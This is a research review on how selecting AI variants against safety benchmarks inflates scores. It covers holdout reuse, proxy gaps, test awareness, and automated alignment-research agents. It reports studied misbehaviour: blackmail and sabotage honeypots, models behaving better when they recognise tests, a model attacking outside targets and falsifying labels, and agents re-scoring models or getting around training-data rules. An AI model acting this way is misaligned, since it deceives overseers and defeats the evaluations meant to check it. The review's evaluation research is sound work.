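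Each time the explorer set a new record, another agent read its logs and summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then received this summary and the training data, but not the selection set, the explorer's code or its logs. For 38 of 41 records, the fresh agent's model came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Summaries of 64 tokens also succeeded for 38 of the 41 records. Bertran and colleagues tested fresh agents without a summary on six datasets. These agents scored only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries did carry useful information.

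In one case, the explorer had built a language model with about 30 non-default settings. Summaries as short as 16 tokens preserved its performance, but it became much worse with 8-token summaries, which were too short to include important settings such as the batch size.

In a second experiment, the explorer received only one bit of feedback on each new model, indicating whether the model had beaten the best so far. On all eight datasets, it still did as well as or slightly better than the explorer that saw full scores.

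### How a short description limits inflation

Both experiments restrict how much the final model can depend on the selection set, and that leads to a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the information from the selection set can take only *M* possible forms, and each form leads to a particular model. For any score between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selection-set score of every one of those models is within this distance of its true score:

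√(ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*n*))

This is the usual argument for *M* variants fixed in advance. It also covers an adaptive search, because *M* counts every model the search could have produced, including those the team never built.

With one-bit feedback, *M* is the number of possible patterns of improvements. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 attempts and at most seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the other six could fall anywhere among the remaining 49 attempts, which gives about 14 million patterns. For a 32-token summary drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, *M* is about 10 to the power of 165. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed margins in percentage points are:

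| Source of the variant | 200 items | 5,000 items | 50,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 50 variants fixed in advance | ±13.8 | ±2.8 | ±0.9 |
| Seventh improvement with one-bit feedback | ±23.5 | ±4.7 | ±1.5 |
| A 32-token summary | ±97.9 | ±19.6 | ±6.2 |

For classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues used a tighter version of the bound, which reduced the 4.7-point margin on CIFAR-10 to about 2.5 points. The gaps they observed on their five classification datasets were between 0 and 1.9 points, well inside these margins.

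The margin for summaries is much too wide, because it treats every string of 32 tokens as equally likely when almost all of them are gibberish. It also applies only to the fresh agent's model. If that model does as well as the explorer's, that suggests, but doesn't prove, that the explorer's score was sound too.

The small gaps don't show that short descriptions prevented overfitting, because a test with 5,000 items is hard to overfit anyway. At 94% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.3 points, and the top score among 150 equally good variants with independent errors would be inflated by only 0.9 points.

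Bertran and colleagues therefore also tried to make the explanation fail. If an explorer's advantage comes from particular items in the selection set, a fresh agent with a short summary shouldn't be able to reproduce it. They gave explorers full access to the selection items and told them to maximise the score by any means. On some tasks, they shrank the selection set, to as few as 200 items for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels that rewarded memorisation. The explorers soon began training on the selection items.

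Of the 102 records set in these runs, 38 were overfitted, with a selection-set score more than 10% better than the held-out score. Bertran and colleagues gave fresh agents summaries of up to 128 tokens and flagged a record if the explorer's score was more than 5% better than the fresh agent's. The test flagged all 38 overfitted records (100% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 (91% specificity).

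That is good evidence that the method catches blatant cheating. It is weaker evidence about gradual inflation in an ordinary development loop, because a 5% threshold allows an excess of about 4.5 points on a score of 90%. The perfect sensitivity is also less surprising than it sounds, because any gap above 10% will automatically exceed the 5% threshold if the fresh agent's model scores about as well as the explorer's on held-out items.

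### Whether the reassurance applies to safety tests

The most obvious difference is the size of the datasets. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which presents a method for restoring safe behaviour in fine-tuned models, used 320 test items from HarmBench, 251 on prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model processes) and 200 on excessive refusal, though several of its other sets had more than 1,000. Even the smallest main selection set in the study by Bertran and colleagues had 5,000.

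With 200 items, the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful. Suppose a team gets one-bit feedback, with the same limits of 50 attempts and seven improvements, and the seventh improvement scores 90%. Even the tighter bound guarantees only a true pass rate above about 71%, which is below the 80% baseline in the running example. For a 32-token summary, the bound guarantees practically nothing. If the summary were effectively a choice among 1,000 standard recipes, the margin would still be 16 points. The score may still be accurate when the bound is too weak to confirm it.

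Researchers have measured the effect of test size on capability tasks. In Hu and Tang's loops, the inflation was much smaller with 256 items than with 16. Larger tests don't remove the problem, though. Sun and colleagues had a language model propose changes to a program that classifies forest cover, with up to eight proposals in each of 200 rounds, and reused evaluation sets of 2,000 or 10,000 items. Under one of the selection rules they compared, 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. That figure reflects both adaptive reuse and ordinary selection luck. The false improvements seem to have done little lasting harm, since a much stricter procedure accepted none and finished with true performance within 0.04 points of the best alternatives.

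None of these measurements comes from a safety evaluation. The closest is the chatbot-preference task in the study by Bertran and colleagues, which used people's judgements of which replies were more helpful or harmless. Fresh agents reproduced all four of the explorer's records on this task, but it had a selection set of 5,000 items and human labels.

Many safety tests use a language model as the judge, and a development loop can adapt to that judge's biases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that models trained on a judge's feedback may pick up its biases, such as a preference for long answers, instead of improving. It doesn't measure how much this raises safety scores. Short summaries wouldn't reveal the problem, because "Write longer answers" takes only a few tokens, and a fresh agent could follow it and get the same undeserved gain on new items. The gain would be part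 of the proxy gap, which the next section covers.

Safety teams also have more freedom over training data. In the ordinary runs by Bertran and colleagues, the training examples were fixed and the explorer mostly changed how the model learned from them. A safety variant often includes new training examples, which the team may write after studying the test. Thousands of examples can carry far more information about test items than a 32-token summary can. The deliberate-overfitting runs measured the extreme case, in which agents train on the selection items themselves. None of these studies measured the milder case of a safety team writing new examples that only resemble the test.

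*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes a related failure in which a language model searching for better programs ends up with code that fits the particular configurations used to test it. Repeated selection on configurations visible to the search is enough to cause this, even without any intention to cheat.

A short summary may not be a reliable safeguard when the test is public. "Write training examples in the style of MASK" is a very short instruction, but a model that saw the published MASK items during its original training could use it to produce examples very close to them. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the fresh agent knows nothing about the selection set beyond what the summary contains. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend repeating the experiment on data collected after the agent's training data ends.

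## Gains on the test that do not carry over to other situations

The proxy gap, between doing better on a test and behaving better, can remain even when a team scores its winner on fresh items. Suppose two variants in the running example both pass 90% of an unlimited supply of new items, but one makes the model more honest in general and the other makes it honest only in situations that resemble the test. Their item-by-item results could be identical. Statistical corrections use only those results and the number of trials, so they would come out the same for both variants. To tell the variants apart, the team has to observe them in other kinds of situation. Investors eventually get such a check from live returns.

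Models given the same alignment fine-tuning, the late stage of training meant to instil the wanted behaviour, can still behave differently in new situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on different descriptions of their intended character, then gave both identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values, depending on the description.

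### Training on cases that resemble the test

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured a proxy gap directly. They work at Anthropic and wanted to stop its Claude models from taking harmful actions when working autonomously. In the best-known fictional test scenario, a model with access to company emails faces a shutdown and discovers an affair it could use for blackmail. Two other scenarios give it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call planted temptations like these honeypots. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.

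The team first tried training on cases like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of new scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated responses under extra instructions, which encouraged the model to reason about its values, and removed those instructions before training. That worked much better, especially with more data:

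| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misaligned actions, average of three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising people on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

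A fall from 22% to 1% is probably far too large to be luck. The training scenarios also differed from the test scenarios, so fresh honeypots of the same kind would probably show a similar improvement. But training on similar temptations did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which cover a broader range of failures. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

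The "difficult advice" training data in the last row of the table looks very different from the honeypots. The user has the dilemma, and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Training on this dataset matched the best honeypot result with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and also produced the model that did best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

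Choosing a different subject produced little of this gain by itself. Claude had also rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should think and act. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

Other broad training also carried over. The team trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none designed around the honeypots. Training on a large set of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments on a smaller model, the advantage persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns reward.

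Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company trained on honeypot-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the two models differ in many other ways.

The audits are only another proxy, and the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that none of their tests detect. They also tried many versions of their datasets, so the lowest honeypot rates may be due in small part to luck. A team might also favour broad gains by selecting variants on several different benchmarks, as the next section discusses.

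Training on cases like the test can be sensible when the problem is narrow, because the test then covers nearly everything the team wants to fix. Kutasov and colleagues accept it for such problems, including a model's weakness to one particular jailbreak. The blackmail scenario was meant to reveal a much broader problem, so fixing the model's behavior in that scenario alone achieved little.

### Models that recognise a test

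A proxy gap can also arise because the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model passes every item it recognises as a test and 80% of the others. If it recognises none, it scores 80%. A new variant that recognises half of them scores 90%, although it behaves no better in situations it does not recognise as tests. The variant would also score 90% on fresh items with the same telltale features.

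Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. In *‘I think you’re testing me’*, Nolan (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often does, citing the system card, the technical report that Anthropic published with the model. The model's blackmail rate may therefore be near zero partly because it recognised the test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using another model to search Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for passages about how Astra would be graded, rewarded or monitored. The card says that evaluations with such reasoning "can be treated similarly to contaminated evals", meaning tests that the model saw during training.

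Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also evaluated Astra and found that it expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

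In one of its own tests, OpenAI gave Astra extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier, unauthorised target in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses this result to support its description of Astra as the company's most aligned model. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI expanded its warnings that a rate of zero on this test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

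Another test in the same card supports that warning. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Test awareness also makes this result hard to interpret. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and it may have attacked for that reason. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look either worse or better than it is.

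A team can check whether awareness of being tested explains an improvement by comparing models only on tasks where neither shows signs of it. OpenAI did this in a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with each model continuing the same earlier conversations. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it showed awareness more often (9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8%). On tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, which suggests that expressed awareness did not cause the improvement.

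The check cannot rule out that a model recognises a test without writing that down. OpenAI also found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than earlier models, so a variant that shows fewer signs of awareness may still recognise tests just as often.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the system card, reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra again showed more signs of awareness. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder over time. This is plausible, but unchanged scores alone can't show whether the underlying behaviour got worse.

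### Selecting with a test and training on it

A team with a test for misalignment can train models to pass it, or use it only to decide which finished models to keep. Both uses favour models that pass, but they can have very different effects on how strongly a pass indicates that a model is aligned.

Suppose a team draws training ideas at random from a list, and 90% of the ideas produce a misaligned model. Its test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 trained models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. The other 900 would be misaligned, and 90 of those would pass too. A passing model is therefore aligned half the time:

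P(aligned | pass) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

If the team trains its models to pass the test, and a small change is enough to make any misaligned model pass, training will probably find that change without making the model aligned. Almost every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls to the original 10%. This depends on how training behaves in practice, so it isn't a mathematical certainty.

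If the team uses the test only for selection, it can discard each failed model and draw a new idea until a model passes. Each attempt has a 9% chance of producing an aligned model that passes, a 9% chance of producing a misaligned model that passes, and an 82% chance of failing. The chance that the process ends with an aligned model is:

0.09 + (0.82 × 0.09) + (0.82² × 0.09) + … = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5

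The team will need between five and six attempts on average, but the extra attempts do not make a pass less trustworthy, because the team stops at the first model to reach a fixed standard rather than reporting its highest score.

A model that passes the test can still be unlikely to be aligned if good ideas are rare or the test is weak. If only 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

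The argument also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful when one team comes up with all the ideas. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard and none of the team's ideas work, and a 50% chance that it is easier and 20% of them work. An average idea still has a 10% chance of working, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the team keeps trying ideas until a model passes, it will eventually get a pass even if none of its ideas work, so the overall chance that the passing model is aligned is only 35%. If the first pass comes on the tenth attempt, the chance is about 21%, because nine failures are evidence that the ideas are bad. The number of failures therefore matters even if the team learned nothing from them.

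Researchers usually do learn from failures, which changes the calculation again. They may fix whatever the test detected and leave the rest of the problem in place, so that more misaligned models pass. If the share of aligned models stays at 10%, and 90% of those still pass, the value of a pass falls quickly:

| Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
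| 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

For example, suppose the share of misaligned models that pass starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points after each failure, up to 90%. The first model to pass would then be aligned about 28% of the time. The researchers would effectively have trained against the test by hand.

Learning from failures can also help, because it may lead to better ideas. The general rule is:

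odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

If lessons from earlier failures raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%, while the share of misaligned models that pass the test doubles to 20%, a model that passes has about a 66% chance of being aligned. The test has become less reliable, but the models have improved enough that the net effect is good. By the same rule, training on a test can sometimes be worthwhile if it improves the models more than it weakens the test.

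In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training on data that resembled the honeypots greatly raised the pass rate on them but did not improve audit results, so passing a honeypot became weaker evidence of good behaviour. Training on the difficult-advice data improved both results.

### Failures too rare for the test to find

A model with a perfect score on a realistic test may still fail occasionally. If a model fails at a rate *r*, the chance that it passes all 200 independent items is (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰, which is 5% when *r* is about 1.5%. Zero failures in 200 items therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. A model that fails 1.5% of the time would fail about 15,000 times in a million uses. For larger tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of items.

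The GPT-6 Astra card includes failures much rarer than that. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In the coding simulation, 34 of the 54,218 tasks received a flag for serious misbehaviour. A 200-item test would probably miss failures at either rate:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 200 items | Items needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
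|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 5% | 200 |
| 0.17% (falsified labels) | 71% | about 1,800 |
| 0.063% (serious coding flags) | 88% | about 4,800 |

Apollo found the same falsification in 36 of 100 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. If it had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

A perfect score is less convincing when the team picked the variant from many. If a team tries 150 variants and one passes all 200 items, the 95% upper limit on that variant's failure rate rises from 1.5% to about 3.9%, assuming independent errors. Even this limit is too low if the items are near-copies of each other, because 200 versions of one scenario provide much less evidence than 200 different scenarios.

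The limit also applies only to items like those tested. Apollo ran a version of the data-labelling task in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 of these runs, which puts the limit at about 0.015%. Without the explanation, the observed rate was more than ten times that limit.

An average over failures of different severity can hide a change in the serious ones. In the coding simulation, 13.62% of Astra's tasks received a flag for minor misbehaviour. If the rate of serious flags doubled, the share of tasks with any flag would rise by only about 0.06 percentage points. An improving average can also hide a specific problem that has got worse. Astra had fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. A team that selects variants on the average alone could choose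 one that makes a rare but serious failure more common.

### Whether alignment auditing should have a score

Researchers disagree about whether alignment work should aim to raise a score at all, since better scores can hide unchanged behaviour. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) argues for a common measure of progress in alignment auditing, the investigation of models for concerning behaviours or goals. Researchers would plant a hidden flaw in each of a standard set of models and have an AI agent look for it. An auditing tool would count as progress if it helped agents find the flaws more often.

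Marks wants this measure because alignment researchers otherwise get little feedback. Designers of language-model architectures can check whether a new design predicts text better for the same amount of computing, while alignment researchers get most of their feedback from how others receive a finished paper. Marks thinks this makes it hard to tell which research is working, leaves newcomers unsure what to do, and gives a small group of leading researchers too much influence. With a shared measure, researchers could test whether a tool helps before they publish.

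Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, strongly disagreed in the comments. He argued that great science produces new ways of thinking that nobody can score against the old ones. He thought that if physicists after Galileo had optimised a measure of progress, they would have missed most of what came later, because nobody would have known which measure to choose. Ngo also thinks that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. He wants junior researchers to learn to judge research for themselves and to understand misalignment, rather than optimise someone else's proxies.

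Marks agreed that a bad metric is worse than none, but said he was proposing one particular metric and that Ngo had not shown what was wrong with it. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove an insight is real, and gave the atomic bomb as an example. They still disagree about whether anyone understands misalignment well enough yet to choose the right problems.

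Two other researchers raised more specific doubts about the metric. Ryan Greenblatt worried that the planted flaws would differ too much from the misalignment that concerned him most. Current models are bad at hiding secret aims, so provoking them into misbehaviour works well, but he didn't expect that to work on the models he worried about. Fabien Roger expected most auditing methods to find a given flaw either almost always or almost never. He therefore cared less about raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% than about finding flaws that existing methods miss completely and tools that reliably expose them.

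If an agent searches for the same planted flaw a thousand times, researchers will know its success rate on that flaw very precisely, but they will have tested only one kind of flaw. To estimate how well a tool finds unfamiliar flaws, they need to test it on many different kinds, including some that its designers have never seen.

Marks acknowledged that the field was far from having this. His team had only one high-quality model for open-ended audits, so it had to develop and test its agents on the same one, which he called "obviously a massive no-no". Building that model had taken the equivalent of 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work, though Marks estimated that another of similar quality would take 1.5 to 3 months. He also wanted tests based on flaws that arose naturally in released models, because tools that find planted flaws may not find natural ones.

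## What the records of automated alignment research show

Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that researchers typically publish only the ideas that worked. AI agents log every failed attempt by default, so the best-documented search on safety benchmarks is one that agents carried out. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour, and analysed 1,601 of the methods the agents proposed. That paper is the revised version of the study behind the running example.

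### How the agents searched

The ten failures included deception, jailbreaks, sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of being truthful) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on that model in parallel for up to 48 hours.

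In each round, an agent read the shared leaderboard, searched the literature and wrote a short paper describing a new method. Monitoring models checked whether the code matched the description and followed the rules, which banned benchmark data and training on a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the other agents could see the score and copy the code.

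Each search used three to five benchmarks as its selection set. The agents knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the items. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If a method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

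Chen and colleagues withheld two other tests from the agents: a benchmark for each failure, and Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In Petri, an auditor model invents scenarios to provoke the misbehaviour and talks to the model under test. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both auditor and judge.

According to the first version of the study by Chen and colleagues, the winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks used to compare them. Most searches covered 150 to 220 methods, but the one on reward hacking covered only 44.

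| Failure | Gap closed by the winner | What the hidden benchmark contained |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text-adventure games that reward unethical choices |
| Deception | 82% | A new set of incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Attacks on a model that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people in new occupations |
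| Privacy violation | 57% | Cases under EU data-protection law, from a benchmark also used in the search |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from a benchmark also used in the search |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Longer conversations in which the user pushes back |

### How much of the gain could be luck

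The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, which is unlikely to be luck. If the methods had no effect on those benchmarks, this would happen in about one in 1,000 such studies. The improvement persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the trained models also scored as safer on Petri for almost every failure and conversation length.

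These results show that the methods had a real effect, but they don't measure the upward bias that Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the winning scores. The hidden benchmarks differ from the selection set in more than their individual items, so a lower score on one could reflect inflation, a proxy gap or harder questions.

A rough calculation shows how much luck can inflate the best result. Suppose a search tests 150 methods on three benchmarks with 200 pass/fail items each, the untrained model scores 50% on all three, and the scoring errors are independent. If every method were useless, the best would still appear to close about 10% of the gap. If every method actually closed 26%, the best would appear to close about 36%. If every method actually closed 82%, the best would appear to close about 88%, a smaller increase because scores near 90% vary less.

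Luck of this kind could account for a substantial part of the sycophancy result but only a small part of the deception result. The real figures are probably lower, because the methods shared test items and differed in quality. However, the calculation leaves out adaptive reuse, which would raise them. The agents received a separate score for each benchmark after every attempt and built on one another's best code, so they could learn about the test items as they went.

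Repeating the whole search doesn't remove the bias. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that several searches on deception closed an average of 85% of the gap, close to the 82% in the main run. This is good evidence that the agents can reliably find strong methods. But the 85% is an average of each search's best score, so it is inflated too.

The same bias affects the comparison with people. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. On deception, six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20% of the gap. The researchers received no scores and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents had more than 150 attempts. A few points of luck wouldn't explain the agents' lead on deception, but the results don't show that an agent's typical idea is better than a researcher's. Chen and colleagues don't treat this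 as a direct comparison.

### Which tests stayed untouched

Chen and colleagues chose the methods for the Petri audits and the larger models by taking the top three methods for each failure and picking the one that did best on the hidden benchmark. This made the hidden benchmark a selection set for those methods, though it can still be a clean test for other results.

This step adds little bias. On average, the top score among three equally good methods is about 0.85 standard errors too high, or 2.4 percentage points on a 200-item test with a pass rate of 80%. The ten-out-of-ten result does not have this bias, because it concerns the method already first on the leaderboard. Nobody used Petri to choose anything in the main study, so Petri's ratings are free of selection bias.

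A second experiment used Petri differently, to choose the best of more than 50 sets of training data. Claude Sonnet 5 tested these sets in about 60 hours, trying to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Training on the best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

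Petri was the selection set here, and Chen and colleagues report no separate test of the winner. If 50 candidates were equally good, the best score would be more than two standard errors too high. The proxy gap is a bigger worry, because data that repeatedly scores well with one auditor and one judge may suit their particular tendencies. Anthropic describes the winning data, just over 2,000 examples, as "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production procedure. That ratio compares amounts of data, so it would measure efficiency only if the two models were about equally aligned, and the evidence for that is the same score that picked the winner. Production training also has to correct far more than ten failures.

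Two longer searches used Petri in the same way on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week. The easiest way for a model to look safe in such an audit is to refuse more requests, so Chen and colleagues rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original did. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 for safety but failed this check. The best submission that passed scored 21.6.

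The over-refusal check is noisy, and the winners barely passed it. It rejected a model if the lower end of the 95% interval for its over-refusal rating was above a fixed limit. For the 72-billion-parameter winner, the limit was 1.005 and the lower end was 1.004. In a search like this, the winner's curse can affect the check as well as the safety score. Models that refuse slightly too much tend to have high safety scores, and some of them pass the check by chance. The winner may therefore refuse more harmless requests than its rating suggests.

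### Progress on one benchmark

The largest illusory gains in Chen and colleagues' study came from searches that optimised only one benchmark. Three teams of eight agents worked on jailbreaks, each team with a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. On its team's benchmark, the typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap for HarmBench, 24% for JailbreakBench and 79% for StrongREJECT.

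Almost none of this improvement carried over to other benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winner on three refusal benchmarks it hadn't been optimised for, the average score changed by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each winner improved on one benchmark and got worse on the other two.

Gains of 69% or 79% are far too large to come from picking the luckiest method. In these searches, the proxy gap was several times larger than any plausible effect of luck, so correcting for the number of attempts would leave most of the inflation in place.

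A similar search on prompt injection shows that one hidden benchmark may not be enough to reveal the problem. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimised on. On two unseen tests from the Tensor Trust benchmark, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). But it closed 69.4% on InjecAgent, the main study's hidden benchmark for prompt injection, as a figure in the first version of the paper by Chen and colleagues shows. A team that tested the method only on InjecAgent would have concluded that it transferred almost perfectly.

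Chen and colleagues recommend optimising as many benchmarks as possible. The main results fit that advice, since every search used at least three scores and every winner improved on its hidden benchmark. However, the direct comparison covers only two of the ten failures. More benchmarks also help only if their blind spots differ, because a bad method would pass three tests that all miss the same flaw.

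Even with several benchmarks, a higher score stopped being a good guide near the top of the leaderboard. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues ran 100 Petri audits on each of four methods at different ranks:

| Method | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
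| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the audits came from moving from the lowest-ranked method to the middle-ranked one. The top-ranked method on deception was no safer than the middle-ranked one, within the margin of error. The lowest-ranked method made the model more deceptive than it was before training, even though its benchmark score was positive.

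Chen and colleagues offer several explanations. There may be a limit to what can be learned from the benchmarks, the small models may have reached their limit, or returns may be continuing too slowly to detect with only four methods. Selection luck could also contribute. Whatever the cause, a team choosing among its leading methods would lose little audit performance by picking one from the middle of the table with fewer side effects.

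Benchmark scores also failed to match audit results when the methods compared were of different kinds. In two extra searches, an agent could train a method only if a judge model found the idea sufficiently surprising. On sycophancy, the best surprising method closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% for the best method from the ordinary search, yet it did worse in the Petri audits, where it was only slightly better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the best method from each search closed 41%, but the surprising one was far safer in the audits.

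### What the capability check missed

Training can make a model safer by making it less useful, so the main study tested every method on general knowledge (300 questions), school mathematics (200) and following precise instructions (200). A method failed this check only if the 95% interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the original model's.

Checking only whether the confidence intervals overlap is a lenient rule. If a model gets 80% of 200 questions right, its interval extends about 5.5 points either way, so two such intervals overlap unless the scores are at least about 11 points apart. The intervals are wider at lower scores. Chen and colleagues calculate that the check misses drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points, and say that it rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. An ordinary significance test for two independent scores around 80%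 would detect a drop of about 8 points.

The winners did lose capability. Instruction-following fell for all ten, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop is small enough to be noise on its own, but if there were no real decline, ten drops out of ten would be about as unlikely as ten heads in a row. The reward-hacking winner also lost 10 points in mathematics. General knowledge stayed level or rose for eight of the ten.

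A lenient check is a bigger problem when a search selects among many methods that pass it. A method that lost ten points and passed ranked just as high as one that lost nothing, so nothing in the search discouraged losses too small to fail the check. If giving up some instruction-following makes it easier to raise safety scores, the winners of a long search will tend to be methods that give some up. Chen and colleagues described the methods as "preserving" general capability in their first abstract and changed this to "largely preserving" in the revised version.

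### Submitting the same model again

An agent can also raise its score without a new idea. A monitoring model read the logs of all 1,601 attempts and flagged 39 for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent re-scored the same model to try for a luckier result, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In most of the others, the agent tried to get around the rules on training data. No flagged attempt won, and only one, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three.

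Twenty-six re-runs spread over ten searches add very little inflation. Going from 150 to 153 attempts raises the expected best score by less than a hundredth of a standard error, although re-scoring the current leader raises it more than scoring a random method does. The honest attempts created nearly all of the selection effect, so a team that removed every cheat from its log would still need to correct the winning score.

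Re-scoring played a larger part in the earlier study by Wen and colleagues, also at Anthropic. They gave agents the open problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days on the task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

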